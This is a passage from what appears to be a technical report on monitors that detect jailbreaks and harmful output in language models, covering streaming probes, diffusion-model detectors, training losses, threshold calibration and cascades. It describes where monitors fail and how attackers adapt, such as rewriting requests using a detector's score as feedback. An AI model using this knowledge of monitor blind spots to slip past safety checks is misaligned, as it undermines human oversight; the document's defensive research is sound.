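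Attention entropy also depends heavily on the form of the text. In another test, it distinguished plain harmful requests from school mathematics problems almost perfectly at some layers. When Dang and colleagues replaced the mathematics problems with harmless instructions, the AUC fell to around 0.5 or lower at many layers. The early detections in the timing experiment may therefore reflect the unusual format of jailbreak prompts more than their harmful intent.

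### Recognizing an attack and warning of harm

Dang and colleagues caution that their curves measure how early a signal identifies an attack prompt, not how much warning it gives before harmful text appears. Every response to a jailbreak prompt counts as a positive case, even if the model refuses, so flagging a refusal raises recall without preventing any harm. In the study's main tests, the three undefended models blocked 30% to 41% of attacks from the same seven families.

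To measure warning time, researchers would have to mark the token at which harmful content begins in each successful attack. Suppose an alarm comes after 15 response tokens. If the harmful content starts at token 60, a service that stops generating immediately prevents all of it. If it starts at token 5, the user has already received 11 harmful tokens. The table lists both cases as detected by step 16, although the alarm came before the harmful content only in the first.

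The 32-token limit also leaves out attacks that become recognizable later. On DeepInception, for example, TrajGuard raised its alarm on average more than 50 tokens after that limit. The small gain between steps 16 and 32 therefore doesn't mean that a monitor can safely stop reading at step 32.

The timing results from both studies may not apply to models that reason in writing before they answer. If the service hides the reasoning, a monitor can read hundreds of tokens before the user receives any text, so a delay of 30 tokens may use extra computation without letting any text reach the user. However, a model may discuss a harmful request in its reasoning before refusing it. A score designed for answers could misclassify this as compliance, so a builder would need to set and test the threshold separately on reasoning.

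### Reading a response before any of it exists

A diffusion language model starts with the prompt followed by a fixed number of mask tokens, which are placeholders for the response. At each step, the model processes all the positions together and replaces some of the masks with words, anywhere in the response rather than from left to right. LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, used 256 response positions and 128 steps in the experiments described here.

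Every response position has an activation from the first pass, unlike in an ordinary model, so a monitor can read all 256 activations before the model has chosen any words.

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested whether these masked positions help to detect jailbreaks. They trained one linear classifier on the average activation of the prompt's tokens and another on the average activation of the masked response positions. The data consisted of 2,048 plain requests, half of them harmful, with no jailbreaks. Their detector, ReFuse, combines the two scores:

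score = λ × prompt score + (1 − λ) × response score

The weight λ and the alarm threshold come from a validation set. With λ = 0.5, for example, a jailbreak that scores 0.2 on the prompt and 0.98 on the response positions gets a combined score of 0.59. If the combined score reaches the threshold, the service refuses before showing the user any text.

The next table gives the results on LLaDA-8B. The first four rows show the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last shows the share of harmless XSTest questions refused.

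| Test | No defence | Prompt classifier | Response-position classifier | ReFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten by another language model | 100.0% | 1.7% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| Requests hidden in another task, such as completing code | 100.0% | 23.3% | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| Prompts with mask tokens mixed into the text | 97.1% | 63.4% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| Average over nine sets of harmful prompts | 63.3% | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.3% |
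| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 12.2% | 12.2% | 20.0% | 15.6% |

The two classifiers had almost the same average, but they missed different attacks. The response positions helped most against an attack designed for diffusion models, in which the prompt itself contains masks for the model to fill in. They were much less useful against rewritten requests, which the prompt classifier almost always caught.

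The masked positions contain no response text at this stage, so any information about the request in their activations comes from the prompt. ReFuse is therefore still a prompt-stage monitor in this report's terms. The masked positions may work much like the question a suffix probe adds to the end of a prompt, giving the model extra positions where it can gather information about the request.

The classifier's scores fit this explanation better than the idea that it detects a planned refusal. The median score was 0.9999 for harmful requests that LLaDA refused and 0.9984 for those it answered, but 0.008 for harmless requests it refused. The classifier therefore mainly responds to whether the request is harmful. It still missed some attacks, giving scores of about 0.06 or less to a tenth of the harmful requests that LLaDA answered.

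Results were weaker on Dream-7B, another diffusion model. ReFuse lowered average attack success from 44.3% to 13.2%, but requests hidden in another task still succeeded 87.2% of the time. The response-position classifier stopped none of these, so combining its score with the prompt classifier's could add little.

Attackers can also adapt to the detector. Hazimeh and colleagues had a language model rewrite requests for LLaDA using ReFuse's score as feedback. After nine rounds, at least one version had succeeded for 11.1% of the harmful requests. Keeping the score private would deny attackers this direct feedback, but they could still learn from which requests the service refuses.

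A detector could keep reading the response positions as the model fills them in, but a classifier trained at one step may fail at another. Hazimeh and colleagues trained classifiers at different steps, and some worked well at their own step but much worse at others. Even for reading the fully masked response, training on a mixture of the first 16 steps worked better than training on one that covered all 128.

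## Training a monitor to judge unfinished responses

A streaming monitor has to judge a response from its first few words, but most training examples have only one label for the whole exchange. The simplest way to train a probe on such data is to copy that label to every token, but this labels the harmless opening of a harmful response as harmful.

### One opening with two labels

Suppose two training exchanges have the same prompt about cleaning products, and both responses begin with the same 20 tokens about what the products contain. One response then explains safe storage and is labeled "harmless", while the other explains how to make a toxic gas and is labeled "harmful". A token's activation depends only on the text up to that token, so both exchanges produce the same activations, and therefore the same probe scores, through those 20 tokens.

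Training usually adjusts a probe to reduce its cross-entropy loss. If the probe gives a token a probability p of being harmful, the loss is −log p when the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) when it is "harmless". For a token in the shared opening, the two losses add up to 3.05 at p = 0.05 and to a minimum of 1.39 at p = 0.5. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, training therefore pushes p towards 0.5 throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

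A forecast of 50% is correct for this training set, because half the exchanges with this opening turn harmful. But attacks are far more common in training sets than in real traffic, so the same forecast would be much too high there. A monitor that acted on it would also stop the advice about storage.

Computing the loss only at the last token avoids mislabelling the opening of a response. But according to *Kelp* (2025), which trains a streaming monitor from whole-response labels, it encourages late alarms, because the monitor learns to be correct only at the end. It also leaves scores at earlier tokens unconstrained, which can cause false alarms. *Kelp* penalizes any drop in the harm score from one token to the next, on the grounds that later text can't undo the release of harmful text.

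### Averaging scores and weighting the loss

Cunningham and colleagues kept the whole-exchange labels and changed how the loss uses them. They start by averaging the probe's raw scores z (before the sigmoid) over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t − 15) + … + z(t)] / 16

If one token scores 10 and the 15 before it score −3, the average is −2.2, so a single high score doesn't make the text look harmful. The loss starts at the 16th token, when the first full window is available. Exchanges shorter than 16 tokens get one average over all their tokens.

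The loss then gives each position a weight that depends on its own averaged score:

w(t) = exp(z̄(t) / τ) / Σ exp(z̄(j) / τ)

loss = Σ w(t) × cross-entropy at t

The weights add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how much more weight higher scores get. The study used τ = 1. Suppose an exchange has three averaged scores, −3 and −2 in the opening and 4 afterwards. The table shows the loss at each position for both possible labels.

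| Averaged score | Weight | Loss if the label is "harmful" | Loss if the label is "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.001 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.002 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Total with equal weights of 1/3 | | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Total with the weights above | | 0.03 | 4.00 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights give a loss of 1.73, almost all of it from the opening, so training would raise the opening's scores. The softmax weights give a loss of only 0.03 because the opening gets hardly any weight, so the probe can keep scoring it as harmless.

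The harmless exchange with the same opening has more influence on the opening's scores. If its later text scores −2.5, the opening gets 69% of the weight in that exchange, compared with 0.3% in the harmful one. Training therefore mostly pushes the opening's scores down.

If the label is "harmless", the score of 4 is a confident false alarm, and the softmax weights produce a large loss. The weighting makes more difference in a longer response. With 99 averaged scores of −3 and one of 4, the loss would be 0.09 with equal weights, but it is 3.69 with softmax weights. Penalizing a single false alarm heavily suits a streaming monitor because one alarm is enough to block the rest of a response.

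The temperature sets a compromise between these two kinds of training. At τ = 5, the weights in the table would be 0.16, 0.19 and 0.65, so the opening would count for about a third of the loss. At a very low temperature, only the highest score would count. Cunningham and colleagues also explain why the weights depend on the score itself rather than its absolute value. With the absolute value, a confident "harmless" score of −3 would get more weight than one of −2, and training would penalize the probe for being right about the opening.

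In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, so it only has to store one number between tokens instead of the latest scores. The researchers didn't try training with the exponential moving average.

### Which changes improved the probe

Cunningham and colleagues tested averaging and softmax weighting by training probes without one or both of them. They used the same attacks and refusal rate as in their comparison with text classifiers. The probe with neither let the most attacks through. Adding either one reduced that number, and the probe with both let the fewest through.

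Results improved as the window grew from one token to about 16, but got worse with much longer windows. A long window probably dilutes short harmful passages, much as averaging over a whole prompt does.

The attack success rate of about 1.4% reported earlier came from a probe that read all the layers, and every probe that read fewer layers did worse. Reading all the layers adds little computation. By the study's estimate, an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter model.

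Another way to train on prefixes is to use the highest probability so far as the prediction at each token. This matches how a streaming monitor works, but each prediction then trains the probe only at the highest-scoring position, which can make training difficult. Gradually switching from ordinary predictions to the running maximum is meant to help. In the tests, both versions did worse than averaging with softmax weights.

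These experiments counted an alarm even if it came after most of the harmful text, so they show which probes catch more attacks but not which catch them sooner. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that counting late alarms may underestimate the attack success rate.

### Requiring evidence from several windows

Softmax weighting can also make a probe rely on too little evidence. In a harmful exchange, the highest-scoring window gets most of the weight, so the probe can reduce its loss by recognizing one technical term. To prevent this, He and colleagues compute the training loss on the mean of the K highest windows, the pooling rule described earlier. They argue that the loss function is part of the problem because the Anthropic probe still raised false alarms on harmless scientific conversations, even though its training data included many such conversations.

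With K = 8, suppose one window scores 4 and the next seven highest each score −2. The mean is −1.25, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 22%. A harmful exchange therefore gets a high probability only if the probe finds evidence in several windows. The example assumes the windows come from separate passages, but in practice they can overlap.

A second term in the loss penalizes uneven scores. It is 0.01 times the variance of an exchange's window scores, with higher-scoring windows given more weight. He et al. apply it only to harmless exchanges, where an isolated spike is usually a mistake. In harmful exchanges, uneven scores can be correct because the evidence can appear in separate places, such as a request and a later explanation. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well mostly cancelled its benefit.

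They compared this objective with five other ways of training a probe, including Anthropic's method and Google DeepMind's rolling attention design. The table shows the results for biological weapons, measured with the AUC variant that emphasizes low false positive rates.

| Training method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 56.5% | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Averaging with softmax weights (Anthropic) | 65.4% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
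| Mean of the eight highest windows | 78.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| Mean of the eight highest windows, with variance penalty | 82.2% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Ordinary AUC on Llama was already 97.4% with the Anthropic method and rose to 98.2%. He et al. also report that recall at a 1% false positive rate improved by 35.55%. They probably mean percentage points, since the 16.80% gain they report for the AUC variant is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%.

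The table averages results from two very different tests. One compares red-team attacks with ordinary WildChat conversations, and the other compares harmful and harmless conversations about biology. On Gemma, the new objective beat the Anthropic method by about one percentage point on the first test and about 27 on the second. This supports the idea that the new objective helps most where harmless and harmful text share a vocabulary. A simpler probe, which weights every token by its own score, came within a percentage point of the new objective on the biology test with Gemma, but it can't give a score until the exchange is complete.

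Support was weaker on a keyword-based test of 448 harmless prompts that mentioned agents or toxins in contexts such as crossword clues and typo corrections. All the probes and a fine-tuned text classifier did worse on it than on the main tests. The new objective beat the Anthropic method by 1.5 percentage points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen, but a third method beat them both. Most probes also flagged requests for tips on a computer game about spreading a disease, where the subject comes up throughout, as it does in long expert conversations.

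Performance improved when K increased from 4 to 8 but declined at 16, presumably because the mean then included windows with no evidence of harm. On general high-stakes conversations, the probe trained with the new objective scored 66.5% on Llama, while a fine-tuned text classifier scored 74.0%. He and colleagues suggest that the task was harder for their probe because the labels were loosely defined and the conversations were short, averaging about 300 tokens compared with 3,000 for the weapons data.

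The choice of input to the probe also made a large difference. Most probes read a token's vector after the layer has added its attention and MLP terms, but He et al. got better results by reading only one of the two terms. On chemical weapons, reading the MLP terms improved results by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. Builders who already have labelled data can test this without changing the labels or the loss.

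### Labelling individual tokens

If builders know which tokens are harmful, they can avoid giving each prefix the label of the whole exchange. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces FineHarm, a dataset with token-level harm labels, and uses it to train the Streaming Content Monitor. This monitor is a separate language model that reads text, not a probe on the protected model's activations, but the labelling problem is the same.

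Li and colleagues started with about 43,600 responses that already had whole-response labels. A language model labelled every sentence, and they kept only the responses whose sentence labels agreed with the original label, which left about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They then labelled the content words in harmful sentences, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful and all other words as harmless. Even in the harmful responses, only about a third of the words were labelled harmful.

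The labels are easy to produce but crude. In a sentence about breaking into someone's email, "email" is labeled harmful and "into" is not, although neither word is harmful on its own. Li and colleagues had tried two other methods. In one, they picked out words to which an uncensored model assigned a much higher probability than a safety-trained model did. In the other, they had a language model delete words until the response became harmless. They inspected both sets of labels manually and found neither good enough.

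The monitor learns from three losses. One trains its score for each token, and another trains a judgement of the whole response, c, at the last token. The third penalizes disagreement between that judgement and the highest token score, m:

L = −log(1 − c + c × m)

If c is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the monitor judges the whole response harmful but finds no harmful token, so the loss is 1.27. Raising m to 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.05. Training can therefore use the whole response to improve the token scores. Once deployed, the monitor drops the whole-response judgement and reads only the text generated so far.

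Li and colleagues compared the monitor with language models of the same size trained only on complete responses. The table shows the share of harmless responses that each monitor flagged.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on complete responses, reads complete responses | Trained on complete responses, reads unfinished ones | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
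| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

A model that works well on complete responses can do poorly on unfinished ones. On unfinished responses, the largest model caught 98.4% of the harmful ones but flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. Flagging every response to a harmful prompt in FineHarm would give almost the same result, catching 98.8% of harmful responses and flagging 37.5% of harmless ones. The model may therefore have reacted to the subject of the request before it was clear whether the response was a refusal.

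The Streaming Content Monitor reached a macro F1 of 95.6% to 97.9%, depending on its size. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. About half of the alarms came within the first 10% of tokens, and over 80% within the first 30%.

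A percentage alone doesn't show how much text the user receives. FineHarm's harmful responses average 416 words, so a monitor that stops one of that length at 18% has already released about 75 words. The percentage also doesn't show whether the alarm came before or after the harmful part.

Token labels should help most with responses that change direction, such as a refusal followed by instructions. The comparison doesn't show how much token labels add to the best whole-exchange methods, because Li and colleagues didn't test averaging or softmax weighting. When they trained their own method on whole-response labels alone, it performed relatively poorly and produced frequent false alarms.

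More precise labels can take much more computation. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes how the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) located the first unsafe token in a response to label data for its streaming classifier. The Qwen3Guard team sampled continuations from every prefix of an unsafe response and had another classifier judge them. They looked for the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe, then had a language model confirm it. With ten continuations per prefix, a 400-token response would require 4,000 continuations.

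*NExT-Guard* (2026) argues that token labels are also subjective, because whether a token is harmful can depend on distant context. It reports that even the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard streaming classifier can react to isolated keywords. Token labels may therefore not fix the problem that He and colleagues found with whole-exchange labels.

### When harm starts with the first word

A monitor also learns little about timing from detailed labels if nearly every harmful response in its training data is harmful from the start. Lenin and colleagues found this with HaloGuard 2.0, a text classifier that scores each response token. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in its original training data contained any safe text before the harm, so the classifier could do well in training by judging from the prompt alone.

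One test for this problem used pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. The classifier classified both responses correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. A test set without such pairs could have hidden the problem, because harmful prompts and harmful responses usually occur together.

Lenin and colleagues then trained the classifier further on 106,043 new responses, about half of them unsafe. In 51.2% of the unsafe responses, the harm began partway through. Averaging the weights of the original and retrained classifiers raised macro F1 from 72.8% to 83.6% on six collections of responses and removed 38% of false positives. The report comes from the company that built the classifier. The new data also targeted the original's known mistakes, so training on late-starting harm may not account for the whole improvement.

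A probe trained on whole-exchange labels could also learn to judge the prompt instead of the response, because activations on the response carry information about the prompt. Softmax weighting wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If harmful prompts almost always lead to harmful responses in the training data, the probe can keep its loss low by giving a high score to every response token that follows a harmful prompt. Training on pairs of exchanges with the same prompt but different outcomes raises the loss for this strategy.

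### More evidence and later alarms

Training methods and alarm rules that require more evidence usually reduce false alarms, but they can delay detection. Suppose token scores jump from −3 to 4 when harmful text begins, and the alarm threshold is 0. A monitor that checks each score separately raises the alarm on the first harmful token, while one that averages the last 16 scores raises it on the seventh.

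A moving average also delays the alarm. If the newest token makes up 10% of the average, the alarm in this example comes after six harmful tokens; at 70%, it comes after one. He et al. tested shares from 10% to 70% and found that detection worsened steadily as the share increased, so the slowest setting was the most accurate. Smoothing may allow a lower threshold at the same false positive rate, which would recover some of the lost time. Builders therefore have to measure the delay on their own monitor after setting its threshold.

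The Streaming Content Monitor stops a response once k tokens have scored as harmful. Raising k increased precision from about 84% to 98% but reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for children's products and a higher one for customer service, where false alarms would annoy more users. Their main results used k = 4.

*SentGuard* (2026) judges complete sentences, because judgements on single tokens can be unstable and cause frequent false alarms. It checks the sentences while the model continues writing and releases only text that has passed, so the user waits longer to see the response.

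A rule that needs a long run of high scores can also miss a short harmful answer. Lenin and colleagues therefore required their alarm rule to work on responses of one to three tokens. Their rule stops a response if one token's probability of harm reaches 97.5%, or if two consecutive tokens both reach 70%. They warn that rules based on long runs or window averages can still score well on standard tests, because those tests contain few such short harmful answers.

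## Setting the alarm threshold when the monitor reads repeatedly

A monitor that reads only the end of the prompt compares one score with its threshold. A streaming monitor makes this comparison at every response token, so one high score anywhere in a harmless response can cut it off. A threshold that suits one reading can therefore cause far too many false alarms over a whole response.

Suppose each reading of harmless text has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold. If readings were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 readings would be 39%, by the formula in the section on long prompts.

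To bring the false-alarm rate for the whole response back to 0.1%, the builder would need a threshold that only one in 500,000 harmless readings exceeds.

Checking less often gives the monitor fewer chances to raise a false alarm. *SentGuard* checks text one sentence at a time, and its test responses averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. The formula gives a 15% chance of a false alarm for 160 readings and 1.6% for 16, but the monitor may have to wait for the end of a sentence before raising an alarm.

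### False alarms come in clusters

Readings at neighbouring tokens are correlated because each token's activation carries information from the tokens before it. Smoothing the scores increases this correlation.

In the timing experiment by Dang and colleagues, the accumulated attention signal exceeded its threshold at 1.23% of the steps in harmless responses. If the steps had been independent, about 33% of these responses would have raised an alarm within 32 steps. Only 4.36% did, because the false alarms were concentrated in a few responses.

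A false positive rate per token can rank two monitors in the wrong order. Plain attention entropy was above its threshold at only 0.57% of steps, less than half as often as the accumulated signal, but it flagged more of the harmless responses (5.09%) because its false alarms were more spread out. If one alarm ends a response, the share of harmless responses flagged is the figure that matters to users.

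### Requiring three alarms in a row

Some monitors, such as TrajGuard, act only after three consecutive readings above the threshold. If the readings were independent, this would nearly eliminate false alarms. With a 0.001 chance that any one reading of a harmless response exceeds the threshold, the chance that three given readings all exceed it would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. A run of three could start at 498 places in a 500-token response, so about one harmless response in two million would raise an alarm.

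Correlation between readings removes most of this benefit. Dang and colleagues report a persistence of 56% for false alarms in their accumulated signal. If this is the chance that a reading above the threshold is followed by another, and 0.1% of all readings are still above it, about 20% of 500-token responses would contain at least one high reading and about 7% would contain three in a row. Requiring three in a row would prevent two-thirds of the false alarms, but 7% is still too many for most products.

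Requiring an even longer run of high readings may not solve the problem. With a persistence of 56%, a run lasts 2.3 steps on average, but the flagged responses in the experiment were above the threshold for about nine steps, assuming they all reached the 32-step limit. So they must have risen above it several times, perhaps because of their subject or format.

The rule also delays correct alarms by at least two tokens, and by much more when the evidence is weak. If each harmful token has an independent 80% chance of exceeding the threshold, the first high reading comes after 1.25 harmful tokens on average, and the first run of three high readings ends after 4.8. At 50%, the averages are 2 and 14, and the rule would miss a ten-token harmful passage about half the time.

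### Calibrating on whole conversations

Since the amount of correlation depends on the monitor and the traffic, builders have to measure false alarms on whole harmless conversations. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the monitor on harmless conversations that were not in its training data, using the same smoothing as in the final product.
2. Record the highest score in each conversation.
3. Set the threshold so that only the acceptable share of these highest scores exceeds it.

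With 10,000 conversations and a target of 0.1%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest recorded scores. If the alarm requires three consecutive readings above the threshold, then in step 2 the builder takes the lowest score in each group of three consecutive readings and records the highest of these.

With most monitors, recording only the last score can miss an alarm. A moving average can cross the threshold at token 50 and fall back below it by token 200, when the service would already have stopped the response. *AERIC* (2026), which describes a monitor that reads activations to detect harmful dialogue, uses the final value of a moving average for some of its AUC results, so those results don't measure how the monitor would perform if it could stop a response at any token. The last score is enough in *TRACE* (2026) because its streaming score accumulates risk and never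 falls, so the final value is also the highest.

A monitor that performs well on complete responses can still raise many false alarms when it reads repeatedly during generation. *SentGuard* reports a streaming false positive rate, which is the share of harmless responses that a monitor flags at any sentence. On a dataset of responses that include the model's reasoning, a text classifier called WildGuard had an F1 score of 95.4% when it read complete responses, but its streaming false positive rate was 45%.

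The calibration set also has to be large. If the true false positive rate is 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 conversations will usually contain between 4 and 17 false alarms. A sample of 1,000 will contain about one, which is too few to set a threshold.

The conversations used to set the threshold should be as long as those in the product. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on short prompts, and one of their probes flagged 1.12% of short coding prompts but 82.14% of long ones. The same could happen to a streaming monitor if it is calibrated on short answers and the model then writes long reports.

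Thresholds may not transfer between sources of traffic either. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of opening messages from WildChat. At the same thresholds, they flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chats. Raising the thresholds to bring that rate back to 1% reduced recall. Of the 344 test requests that a model had first refused and then answered, a linear probe missed 270 at the WildChat threshold and 326 at the higher LMSYS threshold.

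Real traffic can also trigger fewer refusals than the calibration data. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two of their text-based systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on production traffic the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. A builder can start with a public dataset, but should recalibrate on the product's own traffic before using the monitor to block anything.

The target false positive rate should specify whether it applies to each response or each conversation. At a rate of 0.1% per response, the monitor could interrupt almost 1% of conversations with ten responses.

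### Measuring recall where it matters

Recall is only meaningful together with a false positive rate. In the study that compared WildChat with LMSYS, the linear probe caught about 2% of the 344 requests when it flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, 22% when it flagged 1%, and 69% when it flagged 10%. Builders should compare monitors at the false positive rate they can accept.

AUC, also written AUROC, is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate from 0% to 100%. False positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so a monitor can have low recall there and still get an excellent AUC.

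Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used a log-space AUROC, the variant behind several results reported earlier. It covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives each tenfold increase the same weight. Scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1, it is:

log-space AUROC = ½ × ∫ recall(10^u) du, from u = −3 to u = −1

The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts for half of the result. The table compares two invented monitors. Monitor A catches no attacks until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and then catches all of them. Monitor B catches 90% of attacks at the lowest false positive rates, and its recall rises in a straight line to 100%.

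| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AUC | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Log-space AUROC | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% | 0% | 90% |

A scores higher on ordinary AUC but would be useless in a product that can tolerate only 0.1% false alarms. Random guessing scores 0.5 on ordinary AUC but only about 0.02 on the log-space version, so a log-space result of 0.65 is much better than it looks.

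Cunningham, Peng and colleagues preferred this measure because recall at a single false positive rate was too noisy. But half of the log-space result comes from false positive rates between 1% and 10%, which are too high for many products. The measure is useful for choosing between designs, but the final decision should depend on recall at the intended threshold. For a streaming monitor, both measures should use the highest score in each conversation, as the calibration does.

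### Measuring when the alarm comes

Overall recall and AUC don't measure how early a monitor detects a jailbreak. Dang and colleagues include timing in their step-by-step results by reporting recall within a given number of tokens. *SentGuard* counts sentences instead of tokens. The table shows its results for three text-based monitors on WildGuardTest, a public dataset.

| Monitor | Harmful responses detected within 2 sentences | Within 6 sentences | Harmless responses flagged at any sentence |
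|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with instructions | 39.4% | 72.6% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 52.8% | 67.3% | 4.0% |
| SentGuard | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 detected more harmful responses than Qwen3Guard within six sentences, but fewer within two. It also flagged four times as many harmless responses, so its lead at six sentences could disappear if both models had the same false positive rate.

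An average detection delay is harder to interpret because it usually leaves out missed attacks. *TRACE*, for example, calculates the alarm's position only for responses that cross the threshold. One monitor might catch 50 of 100 attacks, all at token 10, while another catches the same 50 at token 10 and 40 more at token 60. The second monitor's average delay is about 32 tokens instead of 10, although it is just as fast on the attacks both catch. Recall by horizon avoids this problem because it includes missed attacks in the total.

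Detection delay, as defined earlier, counts from the start of the response. To find out how much harmful text has reached the user, builders also need to know the position h of the first harmful token. If the service streams freely and the model has written D tokens before the alarm, then:

harmful tokens released = D − h + 1, or 0 if this is negative

This count treats everything after the first harmful token as harmful, which is usually a reasonable simplification.

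### How error weights set a policy

Every threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks, and builders can make that tradeoff explicit by weighting each type of error. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on difficult harmless cases, such as questions about past security breaches. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that ordinary users should almost never trigger an alarm, but that an occasional false alarm on a difficult case is acceptable.

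With these weights, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it reduces missed attacks by more than ten percentage points for each point it adds to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The data used to choose the threshold contained only ordinary traffic and short attacks, so the difficult cases affected only the final test results. A builder who wants to protect security professionals from false alarms would have to include their requests in that data.

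Kramár and colleagues had originally given missed attacks a weight of 1. The table shows the results for their selected probe with both weights.

| Test result | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Difficult harmless prompts flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |

The higher weight halved the share of missed attacks but more than tripled both kinds of false alarm. Some of the change may come from training, because the weights also determined which of 100 training runs the researchers kept. Neither column is more accurate in general, so choosing between them requires judging how bad each error is.

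### Ninety attacks among a thousand false alarms

The weights apply to rates, so they don't reflect how many more harmless conversations there are than attacks. If a service has one million conversations, of which 100 are attacks, a monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% per conversation catches 90 attacks and flags about 1,000 harmless conversations. Its precision is 90/1,090, or about 8%.

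| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The table keeps recall at 90% to show the effect of the false positive rate alone. In practice, raising the threshold would also lower recall.

With these numbers, Google DeepMind's weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for missed attacks make one missed attack count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. The weights apply to rates, so one percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten percentage points of missed attacks. But the service has about 10,000 harmless conversations for every attack. For every million harmless conversations there are about 100 attacks, so one percentage point of false alarms is 10,000 conversations, while ten percentage points of missed attacks is only 10 attacks.

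### What an alarm can justify

Whether 8% precision is good enough depends on what the service does after an alarm. If acting on a real attack prevents harm G, and acting on a harmless conversation costs L, the action is worthwhile when precision exceeds:

break-even precision = L / (L + G)

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a different problem, in which a monitor prompts a model to reconsider a step in its reasoning. It estimates that this breaks even at 20.5% precision, so a mild intervention can be useful even if most alarms are false. The estimate optimistically assumes that the monitor can locate the error exactly.

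Refusing at the end of the prompt prevents all the harm, but a harmless user who is refused loses the entire answer. At 8% precision, the service refuses 11 harmless users for each attack it stops. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, as it might be for help with weapons, refusing is justified at any precision above 0.1%, and 8% is well above that. If an attack is only five times as bad, refusing is justified only above 17%, so the service should choose a milder response.

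Pausing for a second check only makes a harmless user wait briefly, so it can be justified at much lower precision. Cunningham and colleagues let their first check flag more traffic because an alarm there only sends the conversation to a stronger classifier.

Once the service has started streaming the response, stopping it prevents less harm with each token sent. If an attack is 20 times as bad as a false refusal, the break-even precision is about 5% before the user has received any harmful text. After 80% of the harm has reached the user, stopping prevents only a fifth of it, and the break-even precision rises to 20%. An alarm with 8% precision would justify stopping the response at the start but not at the later point. Later alarms may be more precise because the monitor has read more text, so builders should measure precision separately at each horizon.

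If an alarm comes after the user has the complete answer, the service can only take follow-up action. Automatically suspending accounts at 8% precision would punish about 11 innocent users for each attacker. Human review is easier to justify, although reviewing 1,090 alarms at five minutes each would take about 91 hours. A service that withholds the answer until the final check can still refuse then and prevent all the harm.

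## Combining early and late checks within a compute budget

A cascade reduces the compute needed for monitoring. A lightweight monitor, such as a probe, runs on all traffic, and a more compute-intensive classifier runs only on the conversations that the first monitor scores as suspicious.

### What a cascade costs

The extra compute, as a share of what the main model uses, is:

total cost = first-stage cost + escalated share × second-stage cost

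Suppose a probe adds 0.1% to compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that would add 25% if it ran on all traffic. The total added compute is 0.1% + 5.5% × 25%, or about 1.5% instead of 25%.

These inputs are illustrative and come from different systems. The 0.1% is a stand-in figure from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who also put the cost of using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic at about 25%. The 5.5% is the share that a later Anthropic probe escalated.

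The table shows how the total changes with the escalated share, and what happens if a small text classifier costing 9% replaces the probe.

| Escalated share | Probe first (0.1%) | Small text classifier first (9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35% | 9.25% |
| 5.5% | 1.5% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 11.5% |

The first stage runs on every conversation, so even a fairly small text classifier uses a lot of compute there. If the first stage is a probe, nearly all the compute goes to escalated conversations. Halving the probe's compute would save 0.05 percentage points, while halving the share of conversations escalated would save 0.7.

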